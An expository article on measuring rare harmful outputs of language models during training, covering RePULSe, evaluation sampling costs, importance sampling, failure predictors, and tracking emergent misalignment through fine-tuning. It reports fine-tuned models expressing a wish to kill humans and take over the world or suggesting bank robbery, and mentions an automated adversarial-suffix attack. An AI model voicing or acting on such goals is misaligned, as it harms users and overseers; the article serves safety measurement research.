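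Skipping unlikely tokens could save time. The error is at most the total probability of everything skipped. But to measure a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10%, the skipped outputs can have a total probability of at most one in a million, so the computer would still have to follow a great many unlikely beginnings. For replies of ordinary length, there are far too many beginnings to follow even among the likely ones.

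### Why reinforcement learning stops seeing bad outputs

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to train models to avoid bad outputs. The model writes a batch of outputs, a classifier or another model gives each one a reward, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-reward outputs likelier and low-reward ones less likely. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest versions, the adjustment is proportional to the average over the batch of

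(r(y) − b) × ∇ log p(y | x)

Here r(y) is the reward of output y, and b is a baseline, usually the average reward of the other outputs for the same prompt. Moving the parameters in the direction of the last term, ∇ log p(y | x), makes y more likely. If the reward of y is below the baseline, r(y) − b is negative, so the adjustment makes y less likely.

The model being trained writes every output in the batch, so this adjustment directly lowers the probability of a bad output only if the model writes it. The probability can also fall indirectly. The probabilities must add up to one, so raising some lowers others, and training against one insult may make similar insults rarer. But as Zhao and colleagues point out, the more the model improves, the fewer bad outputs it samples and the fewer direct corrections it gets.

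A simplified example shows how much this slows the training. Suppose a model has only two possible outputs, a good one and a bad one. The bad one has probability p, and its reward is lower by Δ. The model has a single parameter z, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If training moves z in the direction that raises the average reward, at a speed proportional to the slope, p changes at a rate of

−Δ × p² × (1 − p)²

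For small p this is roughly −Δp². One factor of p appears because only a share p of the samples are bad, and the other because a given change in z changes p less when p is small. After a long time t, p ≈ 1/(Δt), so each tenfold reduction takes ten times as long as the one before. If going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 takes 900 steps, reaching 1 in 10,000 takes another 9,000 and reaching 1 in 100,000 another 90,000. DistilGPT2 has millions of parameters that affect many outputs at once, so its training won't follow this formula exactly, but the same shortage of bad samples slows it down.

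The formula also describes only the average effect. Each batch in the experiment contained 500 outputs, and the number of bad ones could only be a whole number.

| Rate of bad outputs | Average number per batch | Batches with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | 1 in 20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 1 in 2,000 |

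At a rate of 1 in 100,000, therefore, only about one in 200 adjustments to the model acts directly on a bad output. The rest only make some harmless outputs more likely than others.

*Goldilocks RL* (2026) describes a similar problem in training models on reasoning tasks with GRPO, a method that compares the rewards of a group of outputs to the same prompt. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the group. The size of the adjustment also contains the factor √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a right answer. This factor is 0.5 when half the answers are wrong, and about 0.003 when 1 in 100,000 is. Toxicity scores are graded, so a batch without swear words still changes DistilGPT2, but the change isn't a response to a bad output.

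A harsher penalty for low-reward outputs doesn't solve this. In the two-output example, doubling Δ halves the time needed, but the next tenfold reduction still takes ten times as long. In practice, harsher penalties also tend to lower the average reward.

### Training a second model to write bad outputs

Zhao and colleagues instead get the bad outputs from a second language model, which they train to write outputs with low rewards. This second model can start as a copy of the main one. They call the method RePULSe, for "Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Low-reward Sequences". Each round of training works as follows.

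1. The second model writes a batch of outputs to the prompt.
2. The software gives each output a weight, so that the weighted batch approximates a target distribution in which low-reward outputs are common.
3. It adjusts the second model to bring it closer to that target.
4. The main model writes a batch of its own, from which the software calculates the ordinary reinforcement learning adjustment.
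5. The software applies that adjustment to the main model, together with a second one that lowers the probability of the weighted outputs from step 2.

The target gives each output a probability proportional to

p(y | x) × e^(−β r(y))

where p(y | x) is the output's probability under the main model and β sets how strongly the target favours low rewards. Suppose β is 5, which is at the low end of the range that usually worked best, and a bad output's reward is three points below everyone else's. The second factor then makes it e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, times commoner relative to harmless outputs. A bad output that the main model writes once in 100,000 tries makes up 97% of the target.

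Because the target includes p(y | x), it favours the bad outputs the main model is still most likely to write, and it changes as the main model changes. In a small test, Zhao and colleagues found that a target tied to the original, untrained version of the model worked worse. They also trained the second model with a method that penalises it heavily for missing any part of the target. If the second model wrote only one kind of insult, the main model would get no direct correction for the others.

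In the two-output example, with a steady supply of bad outputs, the extra adjustment lowers log p by about the same amount at every step, however small p has become. Each tenfold reduction in p therefore takes about as many steps as the last. But with the numbers above, once the bad output is rarer than about 1 in 3 million, it makes up less than half of the target, and progress slows again.

The weights aren't enough without the second model. Zhao and colleagues also tried drawing the outputs in step 1 from the main model, but this soon leads back to the original problem, because weighting can't add an output that isn't in the batch.

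RePULSe uses two batches per round, so it takes roughly twice as much computing as ordinary reinforcement learning. To make the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe updated its main model half as often.

### How the probability and the reward changed

Zhao and colleagues plotted the exact probability of a bad output, on a logarithmic scale, as training went on. REINFORCE and PPO, a more elaborate and widely used algorithm, both reduced it quickly at first and then hardly at all. With RePULSe, the probability kept falling and ended much lower. The average reward was nearly the same for all the methods.

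The improvement would have been hard to see in the average reward. Suppose a bad output scores ten points less than a harmless one. Cutting the rate of bad outputs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million then raises the average by about 0.001. Zhao and colleagues estimated the average from 500 outputs at a time. If the scores had a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of each estimate would be about 0.045, or 45 times the increase.

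A high average reward also doesn't mean that the model writes well. Near the end of training, typical outputs of the main model were "member member" and "contributor contributor". The classifier evidently scored these highly, and nothing in the reward required sensible English. Developers usually prevent this with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. When Zhao and colleagues added a weak penalty of this kind, the results were essentially the same. With a strong penalty, the model wrote phrases such as "good man" and "college professor". With the strong penalty, RePULSe also had a lower probability of bad outputs than the version of REINFORCE that penalizes low rewards more harshly. The two had similar average rewards after subtracting the penalty for moving away from the original model.

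Such a penalty makes some trade-off unavoidable. The original model sometimes swears, so a model that best balances reward against closeness to the original also swears occasionally. Making swearing any less likely must worsen that balance, though perhaps only slightly.

The second model's outputs also show a weakness in the list of bad tokens. Near the end of training, the model typically wrote "member ass" or "contributor ass". The classifier gave these low scores, but "ass" isn't one of the 19 tokens, so the exact calculation counts both outputs as harmless. The curves therefore show the true probability of the listed tokens, but the probability of insults more broadly could be higher and could have changed differently.

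It isn't clear how well the remedy would work on a model that hardly ever produces bad outputs. Zhao and colleagues warn that such a model may give the second model little to learn from. Their target helps a bit, because the second model can learn from any output that scores lower than the others, even if none is bad. They also tried a target that included only outputs below a fixed reward threshold, but it worked worse, probably in part because the second model can't learn from a batch with no such outputs.

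### What sampling would have missed

The training batches would have been a poor guide to the probability, because no single batch of 500 outputs can give an estimate close to a true rate of 1 in 100,000. About 199 batches out of 200 contain no bad outputs and give an estimate of zero. The other one usually contains a single bad output and gives an estimate of 1 in 500, which is 200 times too high.

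Combining 200 batches gives one bad output on average, but the model changes after every batch, so the share of bad outputs in the combined batches is an average over 200 slightly different models. If the probability is falling quickly, that average can be far from the current model's probability.

An evaluator could instead stop at a checkpoint and take a separate, larger sample. Suppose ordinary reinforcement learning has levelled off at a bad-output probability of 1 in 100,000 and RePULSe has reached 1 in 10 million. With 10,000 outputs from each model, there is a 90% chance that neither sample contains a bad output. The evaluator would then report the same upper bound for both, even though one model produces bad outputs a hundred times as often. The evaluator would need about 800,000 outputs from each model to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, and those outputs would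 give only one point on each curve.

For two-token outputs, calculating the probability exactly takes about as much compute as drawing 25,000 samples. Zhao and colleagues had to go back to sampling for larger models and outputs of up to 100 tokens.

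## The cost of sampling at every stage of training

Zhao and colleagues estimated the rate of bad outputs in their two larger models, which answer ordinary requests, only after training had finished. To track the rate throughout training, they would have had to generate several times as many outputs as the training itself did.

### Two measurements at the end of training

The smaller model, SmolLM-135M-Instruct, has 135 million parameters and generated at most 20 tokens per output. The larger, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, has about a billion parameters and generated up to 100. Both were trained on 20,000 prompts, a mix of ordinary requests and ones meant to provoke harmful replies. Scores from a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an output, were used both to train the models and to identify bad outputs. An output counted as bad if it scored below −5 in the SmolLM experiment,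 where scores ranged from about −7 to 7, or below −7 in the Llama experiment, where they ranged from about −10 to 10.

Zhao and colleagues chose these thresholds by reading outputs. Most outputs below the thresholds were egregiously bad, whereas a more lenient threshold would have included a lot of harmless nonsense. They accept that their choice misses some bad outputs, and they probably miss more because of the 20-token limit. In response to a question about how to steal a friend's car, the trained SmolLM generated text that described the question as fascinating and began an explanation that it was an AI without personal experiences. The output ends there, so nobody knows whether a longer reply would have included a refusal.

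| | SmolLM-135M | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts not used in training | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Outputs per prompt | 5 | 4 |
| Outputs per trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs averaged | 10 | 5 |

For each method, the researchers plotted the rate of bad outputs against the average return, which is the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. RePULSe, their method, which trains a second model to supply bad outputs, gave the better trade-off in both experiments. With SmolLM, the advantage appeared only among models with low rates of bad outputs.

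The paper also gives the average return of the worst 0.01% of SmolLM's outputs and the worst 0.3% of Llama's. Zhao and colleagues chose these percentages so that the outputs would score about as low as the ones they counted as bad. This suggests that very roughly 1 in 10,000 SmolLM outputs and 3 in 1,000 Llama outputs were bad, though the rate varied between trained models. One evaluation would then contain about five bad outputs for SmolLM and 30 for Llama. With five bad outputs in 50,000, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.3 to 2.3 per 10,000, which is too wide to compare two training methods. Ten SmolLM runs together would contain about 50 bad outputs, for a relative standard error of 14%, and five Llama runs about 150, for 8%. Variation between runs and the reuse of prompts would make the true errors larger.

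Zhao and colleagues computed the 95% intervals using a bootstrap with 5,000 resamples, which they preferred to the standard interval because the rates were close to zero. But a bootstrap is unreliable with very few values. If they resampled whole training runs, the natural choice for an average over runs, the interval for five runs would be roughly a third narrower than the standard one. The Llama intervals may therefore be too narrow.

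Zhao and colleagues also tested the models with an automated attack that adds ten tokens to a prompt, chosen to provoke a harmful reply. They attacked ten prompts, drew 1,000 outputs for each, and counted an attack as successful if at least one output was bad. RePULSe seemed to lower the success rate, but with only ten prompts, one more success changes a model's rate by ten percentage points.

The comparison between methods also depends on when training stops. RePULSe made two passes through the prompts and the other methods made four, which kept the total number of outputs equal. In these experiments, the extra passes helped the other methods only modestly. With a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model, training took longer to level off. RePULSe could still beat methods that had made two passes, but it did much worse than those that had made four. Zhao and colleagues expect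 RePULSe would eventually do best if all the methods trained for long enough. Plotting the rate of bad outputs over training could test that, but their plots show only finished models.

### The price of a full curve

In the SmolLM experiment, the ordinary methods wrote five outputs to each of 20,000 prompts, four times over. Training therefore generated 20,000 × 5 × 4 = 400,000 outputs, and one evaluation generated 50,000. Eight evaluations generate as many outputs as the whole training run. In general, if training generates T outputs and each of C checkpoints gets an evaluation of E outputs, the curve takes

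C × E / T

times as many outputs as training. The table applies this to both experiments. It is arithmetic from the paper's settings, since Zhao and colleagues didn't measure such a curve. The last row assumes that the rate stays near 1 in 10,000 for SmolLM and 3 in 1,000 for Llama.

| | SmolLM-135M | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs generated in training | 400,000 | 320,000 |
| Evaluations that equal training | 8 | 32 |
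| 100 checkpoints, same evaluation | 5 million (12.5 times training) | 1 million (3.1 times) |
| 100 checkpoints, 100 hits each | 100 million (250 times) | 3.3 million (10 times) |

Counting outputs overstates how much compute evaluation takes relative to training, because training also has to update the parameters after every batch. One SmolLM run took about two hours on a single graphics processor. If evaluation generates outputs as quickly as training does, 50,000 outputs take at most 15 minutes, and 100 such evaluations take at most 25 hours. For Llama, training took about 16 processor-hours, and 100 evaluations would take at most 50. Evaluating this often is practical for small models with short outputs, but not if it takes three or twelve times the compute of a large training run.

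Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind measured a curve of this kind in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), although not for a language model. They trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling over, saved 50 versions of the agent, evenly spaced through training after the unreliable early stage, and ran each one 160,000 times. These 8 million runs took 231 CPU-days. Training had taken only about 275,000 runs, or roughly 11 CPU-days plus the use of a graphics processor.

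The curve didn't decline steadily, and the final version wasn't the most reliable. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of failures in training, similar to the shortage of bad samples that slowed DistilGPT2's progress. But some of the variation must be noise. Two of the 50 versions never fell, and a version that falls once in 110,000 runs falls only about 1.5 times in 160,000, so even 8 million runs in total were too few to rank the best versions.

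### Most of the cost comes late

If every checkpoint gets the same number of outputs, the early estimates are more precise than anyone needs and the late ones are too imprecise. With 50,000 outputs, a rate of 1 in 100 gives 500 hits, but at 1 in 100,000 the sample contains no hits 61% of the time. To get h hits at each checkpoint instead, the total number of outputs has to be about

h × (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/p_C)

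where p₁ to p_C are the rates at the C checkpoints. The smallest rates contribute most to this sum. For a model whose rate falls tenfold between checkpoints, 100 hits at each take 11.1 million outputs.

| Rate at the checkpoint | Outputs for 100 hits | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 90% |

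Skipping the first three checkpoints would save only a tenth of the outputs. If there are 100 checkpoints between the same two rates, with the rate falling by a constant factor from each to the next, the total rises to about 148 million outputs. Checkpoints with rates below 1 in 10,000 still account for about 90% of that total.

A real run may need more outputs. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the rate in the small DistilGPT2 experiment fell quickly and then hardly changed, so most evenly spaced checkpoints would have a rate close to the lowest. Getting 100 bad outputs from each of a hundred checkpoints with rates near 1 in 100,000 would take about a billion outputs. It makes sense to place checkpoints close together while the rate is falling, when each needs fewer outputs, and further apart once it has levelled off.

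Evaluators can also pool the hits from neighbouring checkpoints on such a plateau. If ten checkpoints get a million outputs each and all have a rate of 1 in 100,000, they produce about ten hits each and 100 together. This gives the overall rate with a relative standard error of 10%, using a tenth of the outputs needed to reach that precision for each checkpoint separately. A checkpoint with ten times the usual rate would stand out, with about 100 hits instead of ten, but one with twice the usual rate would be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

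### Fewer checkpoints and the same prompts

Measuring at fewer checkpoints is the simplest way to reduce sampling, but a single checkpoint can be unrepresentative. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether language models learn better if they first practise on artificial sequences of brackets. At training step 10,000, one model with 500 million parameters scored 2.93 points higher on a grammar test with this practice than without it. Averaged over six checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 10,000, it scored 0.28 points lower with the practice, and it scored higher at only two of the six. For the average score on practical tasks, the effect had the same direction at the last checkpoint as in the six-checkpoint average in all 12 comparisons. These are ordinary test scores, so they don't show how much the rate of a rare behaviour fluctuates.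 The humanoid's uneven curve is more relevant evidence, and it suggests that measurements at two distant points can't rule out a bad stretch between them.

Using the same prompts at every checkpoint is another way to save outputs. The variation between prompts then partly cancels when the evaluator compares two checkpoints. With m prompts and independent outputs, the variance of the estimated change is

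(variance between prompts of the change in rate) / m + sampling noise

With fresh prompts at each checkpoint, the first term instead contains the full variance of the rates at both checkpoints. In the earlier example, 1 prompt in 100 yields a bad output 10% of the time and the others never do. If training cuts the 10% to 5%, the average rate falls from 10 to 5 per 10,000. The table gives the standard error of that change, in the same units, when 10,000 outputs are sampled from each checkpoint.

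| Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Fresh prompts | Same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Reusing prompts helps a lot when there are only 100. With 10,000 it makes little difference, because most of the error comes from the small number of bad outputs sampled. An evaluator with plenty of prompts may as well reuse them.

Reusing the same prompts leaves the same gaps at every point on the curve. If none of the prompts are dangerous, the curve stays at zero from beginning to end. It can also miss a problem that appears halfway through training if none of the prompts cover that topic. Occasionally adding a fresh set of prompts guards against this.

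### More outputs only where a decision depends on them

A developer often needs a rough curve across training and a precise number for one checkpoint. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) took this approach to measuring ordinary performance scores. It tested six checkpoints on a development set of 150 problems, chose the one from training step 100, and then ran only that checkpoint on a final set of 945. This took 1,845 problem evaluations, about a third of the 5,670 needed to run all six on the final set.

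They also fixed their choice before the final evaluation, which matters even more for rare outputs. Suppose ten checkpoints all produce bad outputs at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and a developer samples 50,000 outputs from each. The checkpoints will average five bad outputs each, but the one with the fewest will have only about two. A developer who picks that checkpoint and reports its observed rate will typically report less than half the true rate. Drawing a new sample from the chosen checkpoint avoids this bias.

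When the decision depends on a threshold, the first round of sampling can be small. A developer who wants to know which of 100 checkpoints have rates below 1 in 1,000 could start with 3,000 outputs from each, or 300,000 in total. A checkpoint with a rate of 1 in 100 produces about 30 bad outputs and needs no further sampling. One with a rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 74% chance of producing none, and finding none in 3,000 outputs gives a 95% upper bound of 1 in 1,000. The developer can then use the rest of the budget on unclear cases and on the model they intend to release. A curve made this way doesn't show how far below the threshold a checkpoint is, so it can't reveal a rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000.

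### Counting the outputs that training generates anyway

Reinforcement learning already generates many outputs, and in Zhao and colleagues' experiments the reward model scored every one. Counting the scores below the threshold would therefore have taken almost no extra computation. Each SmolLM batch contained 250 outputs, so if 1 in 10,000 scored below the threshold, one would appear about every 40 batches. One pass through the prompts takes 400 batches and would produce about ten.

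As with DistilGPT2's batches, the share of hits is an average over a changing model. If the rate falls steadily by half during the 400 batches, the average is 1.44 times the final rate. If it falls tenfold, the average is 3.9 times the final rate. A shorter stretch reduces this bias but contains fewer hits. The evaluator can also fit a smooth curve to the times of the hits, which uses all of them without treating the model as constant. This works if the rate changes smoothly, but the curve would largely hide a brief jump.

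The choice of prompts causes a second bias, because the model has practised on them. In one test, Uesato and colleagues restarted their agents from situations in which the agents had failed during training. This often found new failures much faster than random testing, with a median of about 10,000 runs for the humanoid instead of 110,000. But one of the five humanoid agents had learnt to handle all of those situations and still failed in others. Someone who tested it only on its old failures would have concluded that it was safe.

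With language models, the bias should be small during the first pass through the prompts, since each prompt is still new when the model answers it. In later passes, the model answers prompts it has already trained on. Sampling outputs on unused prompts at one or two checkpoints would show how large the bias has become, although this takes many outputs when bad ones are rare.

Pooling only works for training that generates outputs from the model itself. Half of RePULSe's outputs come from its second model, so the evaluator has to leave them out. Supervised training uses existing texts and generates no outputs to count.

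### Reweighting one checkpoint's outputs for the next

An evaluator can also reuse a sample from one checkpoint to estimate the rate at the next. This is a form of importance sampling, which corrects for drawing outputs from the wrong distribution. Each old output y gets the importance weight

w(y) = p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x)

which is above 1 if the new checkpoint is more likely to write y than the old one was. The estimate of the new rate is the sum of the weights of the bad outputs, divided by the total number of outputs, good and bad. Harmless outputs add nothing to the sum, so the evaluator doesn't need their weights. If 50,000 old outputs contain 50 bad ones, the new checkpoint only has to score those 50 texts. It generates nothing, and the judge has no new work.

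The weights become unreliable as outputs get longer. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) notes that an output's weight is the product of one ratio per token, and that the variance of this product is severe for long texts. In a simple model where the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, 50 hits of L tokens each are worth about 50 × e^(−Ls²) ordinary hits. The figures below use s = 0.1, which means a typical token's probability changes by about 10% between checkpoints.

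| Length of output | What 50 old hits are worth |
|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 41 hits |
| 100 tokens | 18 hits |
| 1,000 tokens | practically none |

Reinforcement learning uses similar weights to learn from outputs written by a slightly older version of the model. To reduce variance, developers usually weight each token separately rather than the whole output. *CPGD* (2025) omits the weights when training uses each batch only once, and includes them, within fixed limits, when training uses the same batch several times. Such shortcuts can be good enough for deciding which way to adjust a model, but they don't help to estimate the new checkpoint's rate, because setting every weight to 1 gives the old checkpoint's rate.

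The weights are probably closest to 1 late in training, when fresh samples also take the most compute. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that a model's parameters change less between successive saved checkpoints over the course of pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. That makes reweighting more promising at the end of a run. But a small change in the parameters can greatly change the probability of a particular output, and the stages after pretraining may behave differently.

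Reweighting also tends to miss new kinds of bad output. Suppose the old checkpoint insults the user once in 1,000 outputs and gives dangerous medical advice once in 10 million. At the new checkpoint, insults have fallen to 1 in 10,000, but dangerous advice has risen to 1 in 1,000. A sample of 50,000 old outputs contains about 50 insults, each with a weight of 0.1, and 99.5% of the time it contains no dangerous advice. The estimate is then about 1 in 10,000, which looks like a tenfold improvement even though the true rate has risen slightly. In the remaining 0.5% of cases, a single piece of dangerous advice has a weight of 10,000 and raises the estimate to 20%. Although the method is correct on average, nearly every estimate is far too low, so reweighting can fill in points between fresh samples but can't replace them.

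### Learning from earlier, weaker versions

The main purpose of *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* was to make failures easier to find, which it did using data from earlier in training. The median fall rate for five trained humanoid agents was about one in 110,000 runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing one fall, an evaluator would need over 300,000 runs, more than the whole training had taken. Earlier versions fell much more often, and Uesato and colleagues already had records of those falls.

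They trained a failure predictor on the records. It estimated the probability of failure from the starting situation, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the training software had added to the agent's actions. For the humanoid, the starting situation was a standing pose. For their other agent, which drove a simulated car, it was the shape of the track, and a failure was a collision with a wall.

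Using earlier agents' failures to predict the final agent's only works if they fail in much the same situations. Uesato and colleagues consider a simplified case where the probability of failure is g × h, with g depending only on the situation and h only on the version of the agent. If an earlier version fails 100 times as often as the final one, the predictor can learn g about 100 times faster from its records. The estimate of h doesn't need to be accurate, because the search only needs to rank situations by risk.

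To find a failure, they drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling. They accepted each random situation with a probability based on its predicted risk f, and gave failures in low-risk situations more weight to compensate. With a perfect predictor, the best acceptance probability is √f. Accepting situations in proportion to f would run the agent too rarely in moderately risky situations, so each failure there would have a very large weight.

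| Median number of runs | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |

The predictor reduced the work of searching for a failure by a factor of 198 for the car and 3,100 for the humanoid. Finding a fall took six minutes with the predictor, or 76 minutes including its training, instead of 77 hours. The reduction was smaller for estimating the failure rate, because an estimate has to account for every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one it finds. To be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, random testing needed 11,000 runs for the car and 510,000 for the humanoid. Testing with the predictor needed 750 and 15,000, which is 14 and 34 times fewer.

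If the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous situation as safe, the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside it, and using the random sample whenever it contains at least several failures. At worst, this doubles the amount of testing. They also used the predictor to choose among the 50 humanoid versions. After 500,000 random runs in total, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so there was no way to choose among those 36. Using the predictor, they found a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would typically have picked by random testing.

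For a language model, the starting situation would be the prompt, and the predictor would identify prompts likely to yield bad outputs. This saves more sampling when the risk is concentrated in fewer prompts. In the example with one dangerous prompt in 100, a perfect predictor would cut the number of outputs needed to estimate the average rate by a factor of about 110. If every prompt has the same rate, the predictor saves nothing. It also doesn't help estimate the rate for one given prompt, because the evaluator has no other prompts to choose from.

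*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) offers some evidence that results from one version of a language model can help predict where another will change, though it studied correct answers rather than harmful ones. The researchers gave each of two starting models different kinds of further training and measured how much each run improved on individual problems. Improvements at a single checkpoint from one kind of training had correlations with those from another of 0.52 for one starting model and 0.34 for the other. The best predictor from the starting model alone had correlations of 0.36 and 0.17. Part of the agreement between checkpoints arises because both improvements are measured from the same noisy starting score. With separate starting samples, the checkpoint's correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, still higher than the starting model's 0.28 and 0.16. Correlations of this size could help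 an evaluator decide which prompts to sample more heavily, but they are too weak to justify ignoring the rest.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to language models in 2026. They wanted a separate rate for each question, so they had to make bad outputs more common without changing the question. On most of the StrongREJECT questions, their estimates from 1,000 outputs were close to those from 10,000 outputs with plain sampling. Measuring the SmolLM curve at 100 checkpoints, with 50,000 outputs per evaluation, would take 12.5 times as many outputs as were generated in training. Using a tenth as many at each checkpoint would reduce that to 1.25 times, not counting any extra work to set up the sampling. Angell and colleagues tested one question at a time, so their results don't show whether the same reduction is possible for an average over thousands of prompts.

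## Tracking misaligned answers through fine-tuning

Some bad behaviour is common enough to follow through training with a few hundred outputs per checkpoint. The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o, that is, training the finished model further on a small dataset, in this case 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the resulting model, when asked questions unrelated to code, expressed a willingness to kill humans and a wish to take over the world. Training on secure code didn't have this effect.

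Training on other kinds of bad examples can also cause misaligned answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When they asked it for ten ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that Turner and colleagues got similar results with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

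A benchmark of harmful requests can miss this change. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran StrongREJECT on their fine-tuned models and saw no strong sign of misalignment. The models gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but their answers to harmful questions hardly changed.

### How researchers measured the curve

Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, for about 700 steps each time. They sampled 50 answers at temperature 1 to each of eight harmless questions from the earlier studies. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Following Turner and colleagues, they counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

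Schreiber and Goldstein used 240 unfinished sentences instead, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it with the speaker ending the friendship after the model was trained on secure code, but with the speaker hunting the person down with a gun after it was trained on insecure code. They sampled three completions per sentence and compared the two versions' average scores, so they didn't need a threshold.

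| | Outputs per checkpoint | Judge | Spacing of checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | 8 questions × 50 = 400 | GPT-4o mini, share of answers past two thresholds | Saved every 5 steps, evaluated "every 25th checkpoint" |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 240 sentences × 3 = 720 | Claude Haiku 4.5, average score from 0 to 10 | Every 5 steps, in runs of about 40 |

Both descriptions of the spacing are a little unclear. Evaluating every 25th checkpoint would mean one evaluation per 125 steps, but Rao and colleagues also report a result at step 5. Schreiber and Goldstein give a spacing of five steps, but they place the start of misalignment at steps that are all multiples of four.

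In Rao and colleagues' first experiments, misalignment rose sharply soon after training on risky advice began, collapsed within 40 examples of safe advice, and didn't return when the risky advice did. The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they had matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again. The sharp fall was therefore largely a response to the length of the training answers, which one can't tell from the misalignment rates alone.

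In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1's alignment stayed close to that of the secure-code version until step 8, then deteriorated sharply. By then the model had already learnt 93% of what it would learn about writing insecure code. With bad medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier in training, so how it develops depends on the data.

The change looks more gradual when plotted against how well a model has learnt its training examples. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared misalignment with training loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting the examples. In most cases, misalignment rose roughly in proportion to the fall in the logarithm of the loss. A rapid fall in the loss can therefore produce a rapid rise in misalignment without a separate tipping point.

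### What 400 outputs can show

If 400 outputs are independent and the true rate is 20%, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/400), or 2 percentage points, so the estimate will usually fall between 16% and 24%. The difference between estimates from two such checkpoints has a standard error of 2.8 points, so it must be about 5.5 points to be significant.

At a rate of 0.1%, the same sample contains 0.4 misaligned answers on average, and 67% of samples contain none. Finding none only supports an upper bound of about 0.75% on the rate. A model's rate could therefore rise from 1 misaligned answer in 10,000 to 1 in 200 without any visible change in the curve.

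However, fifty answers to each of eight questions aren't 400 independent outputs. Suppose the rates are 70%, 50%, 20%, 10% and 10% on five of the questions and 0% on the other three, for an average of 20%. The standard error of that average is 1.6 percentage points for these eight questions, but about 9 points for questions of this kind in general, because another eight could easily be much more or less provocative.

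The measured misalignment rate depends a lot on which questions the model is asked. Schreiber and Goldstein report that in the original study, Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight questions they had selected because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of adding questions. They fine-tuned the same model several times with different learning-rate schedules, which control the size of each training step. They then looked for pairs of runs in which the one that had learnt the bad advice more thoroughly scored better on alignment. The largest such gap in harmlessness scores was 15.7 points out of 100 on 24 questions about harmful behaviour, but 2.1 points on all 320 questions. With 100 sampled answers per question, random variation between answers gives the difference between two runs a standard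 error of at most 1.4 points on the smaller set. Most of the 15.7 points must therefore have come from the choice of questions, and sampling more answers to the same 24 wouldn't have removed it.

Training the same model again can also change the result. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of their 12 open models twice on insecure code, with different random seeds. Two models became significantly misaligned both times, and three did so only once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight models and thirteen datasets but uses only one training run for each combination, so its error bars don't include this variation.

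### Jumps that measurement can create or hide

Sampling noise alone can make a steady rise look uneven. Suppose the true rate climbs from 0% to 20% over ten checkpoints in equal steps of 2.2 points, and a researcher samples 400 independent outputs at each checkpoint. The standard error of the difference between neighbouring checkpoints grows from 0.7 points at the start to 2.8 at the end. About three quarters of the measured curves will contain at least one apparent fall, and about as many will contain a step that looks more than twice its true size. Before calling a large step a jump, a researcher should draw a fresh sample from the checkpoints on both sides of it.

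A more serious problem arises when the rate grows by a constant factor. In this example, it grows tenfold every 100 steps.

| Step | True rate | Average number in 400 outputs | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 0.004 | 99.6% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.04 | 96% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 300 | 1% | 4 | 2% |
| 400 | 10% | 40 | practically zero |

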